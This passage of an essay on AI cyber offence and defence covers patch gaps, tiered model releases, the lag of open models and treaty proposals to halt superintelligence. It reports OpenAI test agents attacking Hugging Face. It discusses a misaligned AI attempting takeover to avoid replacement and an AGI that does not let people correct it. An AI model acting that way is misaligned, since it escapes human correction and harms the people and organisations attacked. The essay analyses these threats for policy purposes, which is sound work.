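Installing patches takes longer than finding flaws. *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched* describes Project Glasswing, in which roughly 50 Anthropic partners used Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. A published patch protects only those who install it, and it shows attackers what the flaw was.

Models have made that information much more useful to attackers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security repairs to the Firefox browser, and it produced eight working attacks on unrepaired copies. It also produced eight full attacks from 21 repairs to the core of Windows. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the slowest took about 5.7 hours. Meanwhile, security teams often have to test a repair before installing it, in case it crashes their systems, and may have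 to take those systems offline.

Keeping the strongest models away from the public does not solve this problem. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, had turned Firefox repairs into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The repairs were public but had not yet reached users. So once a repair is public, a weaker model may be enough to exploit the flaw, and the defenders' advantage in finding flaws no longer helps them.

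The NCSC advises organisations to repair flaws within hours, not days. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible "self-healing network", in which an organisation's own AI would find flaws in running software and repair them without waiting for the supplier. This could close most of the gap. But the AI would need permission to change the organisation's programs, often before anyone had checked the changes. In Luuk's terms, this would give it a great deal of control, and a mistake or a bad goal could do damage throughout the network.

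### One model, two sets of safeguards

Developers have tried to give these abilities to defenders without giving them to everyone. In August 2026, days after delaying the release of its Astra model because of its hacking abilities, OpenAI offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models had been refusing requests from many defenders. In September, Anthropic released one model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards, and OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra to selected testers. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also requires separate vetting for cyber functions.

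Vetting works better than a filter alone because the company can check who is asking and what they are responsible for. The company can still make mistakes, and someone could steal a vetted customer's account.

These limits restrict customers but not whoever holds the model. AISI could test both Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled because the safeguards are separate from the ability, and the developer can disable them too. Of the four thresholds for catastrophe, tiered release raises only the one for outside users. Restricting the holder would also require the arrangements described earlier, such as dividing control of the weights.

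Tiered release adds to the power of the company that holds the AI, because the company decides who gets the best defence. It could refuse a competitor or a government it disliked. Limits on customers also don't restrain a system inside the company. The OpenAI agents that attacked another company in July 2026 were taking part in OpenAI's own tests, with no customer involved.

### How long a defender's lead lasts

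A developer loses control of a model once its weights are public, so defenders have a chance to prepare between the release of a leading closed model and the release of an equally capable open one.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put the gap in cyber ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On short exercises, the best open model at the time, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model released four months earlier. In simulated networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier.

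Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a lag of 5.7 months. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber ability. The gap in general ability may be larger than public tests suggest, since *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate it by almost half compared with private tests. But the NCSC expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

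A few months can make a large difference if defenders use them well. If 100,000 organisations shared a dangerous flaw that only the leading model could find, and half of those still exposed repaired it each month without revealing it to attackers, about 6,000 would remain exposed after four months and about 800 after seven. But most organisations do not have access to the leading model, and an attacker may not need to wait for an open model to match it. A state with its own advanced laboratory or stolen weights might have no lag.

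The lead also depends on the defenders' model continuing to improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lead of four to seven months means the defenders' model can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the attackers' model. If the defenders' model stayed at a fixed limit while others improved, the lead would disappear within months. After two years, the other models would be completing tasks about 34 times as long as they could at the start. AISI doesn't claim to know how long the trend will last.

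Defenders are ahead of their opponents because they have access to stronger models. A limit low enough to exclude catastrophe would eventually stop defenders from getting even stronger ones, which is a serious problem for limited AI. After that, a limited AI could keep protecting people only if its defences didn't depend on being ahead, as with proofs, or if the opponents stopped improving too.

### Byrnes's doubts about defence

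The difficulty is greater against an AI that is itself trying to take over. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that powerful, well-intentioned AGIs would in many scenarios fail to stop bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, the defending AGIs may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them do what is necessary. It may also be necessary to prevent bad AGIs from being created.

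Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remaining options are extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI, creating a massive defence system, or relying on a friendly AGI that does not let people correct it. Such an AGI would be close to what Bostrom calls a sovereign, and relying on it would mean giving up the idea of a limited AI.

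Limiting a defensive AI would ease one of Byrnes's problems and worsen another. People could more safely give it access to their computers if it couldn't do much harm there. But if attack is already easier than defence, making the defender weaker than the attacker would put it at a further disadvantage.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds a legal difficulty. The owners of a defensive AI are liable for what it does, so, like the law-abiding AI discussed earlier, it might not be allowed to enter somebody else's network to shut down a dangerous AI. Good AI might therefore fail to stop bad AI even if it were strong enough to do so, contrary to a hope associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

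One reason for hope in the same essay is that the first dangerous AIs might reveal themselves while they are no more capable than people. A misaligned AI that expects its developers to replace it soon may attempt a takeover despite poor odds, because waiting would mean certain defeat. Others may be overconfident, or want something less ambitious than control of the world. A limited AI could help defeat these early AIs, but that would help against later, stronger ones only if people used the warning to prevent them.

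In one case, a less capable model has already helped defend against an attack. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. So a defender does not always need an AI as strong as the attacker's, perhaps because defenders know their own networks and can switch machines off. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital cannot.

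### Protection by agreement

A limited AI would have much less to protect against if governments enforced a halt to the development of superintelligence. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, has three phases. In the first, countries would pass laws and create institutions that should keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they would build an international system of oversight that could survive rivalry between states. They would wait until the third to work towards transformative AI that people can control, based on a science of measuring intelligence and on engineering methods that make systems safe by design.

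Developers cannot justify a limit on a system's abilities without measuring those abilities, and current methods for doing so are poor. ControlAI would first stop the AI race, then use the time to develop better methods. Its plan requires restraint before anyone builds a safe, powerful AI, whereas a pivotal act would need the powerful AI first.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, whose caps on computation were discussed earlier, has no fixed end date. It would postpone superintelligence until people have found adequate ways to deal with its risks, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues do not ask governments to share MIRI's belief that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Many people put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and they ask what governments should do if it is "only" that high.

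Their treaty is more explicit about force. As MIRI summarises it, the first of its fifteen articles forbids signatories to develop superintelligence or to allow anyone in their jurisdiction to do so. Signatories need not enforce the ban on countries outside the treaty, but they must help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to enforce it. If a state tries to build superintelligence anyway, others may impose sanctions and freeze assets. If nothing else works, they may carry out narrow cyber or military operations against the facilities involved.

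States would still have to stop a determined violator, but they would use means they already have. This reduces the danger of giving one holder an AI that can overpower everyone, though powerful states could still abuse their authority or attack a harmless facility by mistake.

The AI's contribution could be modest. If a secret training run takes a year and monthly inspections each have an independent 10% chance of finding it, the inspectors have a 72% chance of catching it before it finishes. An AI that raised the monthly chance to 30%, for example by finding inconsistencies in records of electricity and chip sales, would raise the overall chance to almost 99%. False alarms would also matter, because with 5,000 sites and a false alarm in one inspection in a thousand, inspectors would have five innocent sites to investigate every month.

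A halt would also make cyber defence easier. The treaty would let people keep using existing models, so attackers would eventually have abilities like Astra's. But without stronger models, the stock of flaws that the best models could find would be roughly fixed, and every repair would reduce it. At present, each new generation of models finds more. The stock could still grow under a halt if people wrote faulty software faster than they repaired it.

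### Whether competitors would keep the limits

The usual objection to any limit is that competitors will drop it. AISI's figures show some of the pressure to do so. A long simulated attack cost about $85 to run on the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards also did little to impede AISI's tests of the two open models. A security company that keeps meeting refusals can therefore switch to a cheaper model with fewer limits, and the developer of the limited one loses a customer.

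Developers can have a strong incentive to drop their limits even when everyone would prefer the limits to stay. Suppose that each of five developers could earn 30 by dropping its limits, but that doing so adds risk equivalent to a loss of 10 for every developer, including itself. Each developer then gains 20 by dropping its limits, whatever the others do. If all five drop them, each earns 30 but loses 50, leaving it 20 worse off than if none had.

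One reply is that an agreement can change these payoffs. A penalty deters a violator if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is more than 20. With a 72% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be at least 28, and with a 99% chance, just over 20. Imposing such a penalty on a powerful state would be hard. Abecassis, one of the draft treaty's authors, compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition, and points to former enemies that have allied against an urgent threat to both. Such coalitions depend on their members agreeing that the threat is real, and states may disagree about when AI becomes dangerous.

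Developers convinced of the danger might also see less to gain from racing. In the same example, if a developer believes it would lose 40 instead of 10 from its own unlimited AI, it does worse by dropping its limits, even if nobody else keeps theirs and nobody punishes it. This is the strongest reply to the objection, because it does not rely on inspectors or armies. But belief in the danger has not been enough so far. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called superhuman AI the greatest threat to humanity's survival, while describing his company as "before anything else … a superintelligence research company". He might believe both that the danger is real and that somebody else would build it if OpenAI stopped, and only an agreement that bound the others would address the second belief.

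Companies sometimes hold back voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it delayed Astra in August 2026. By the end of November it had released both Astra and the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra, with restrictions on their cyber functions. A delay of weeks can help defenders prepare for one model, but the plans of ControlAI and MIRI require every developer to hold back for decades.
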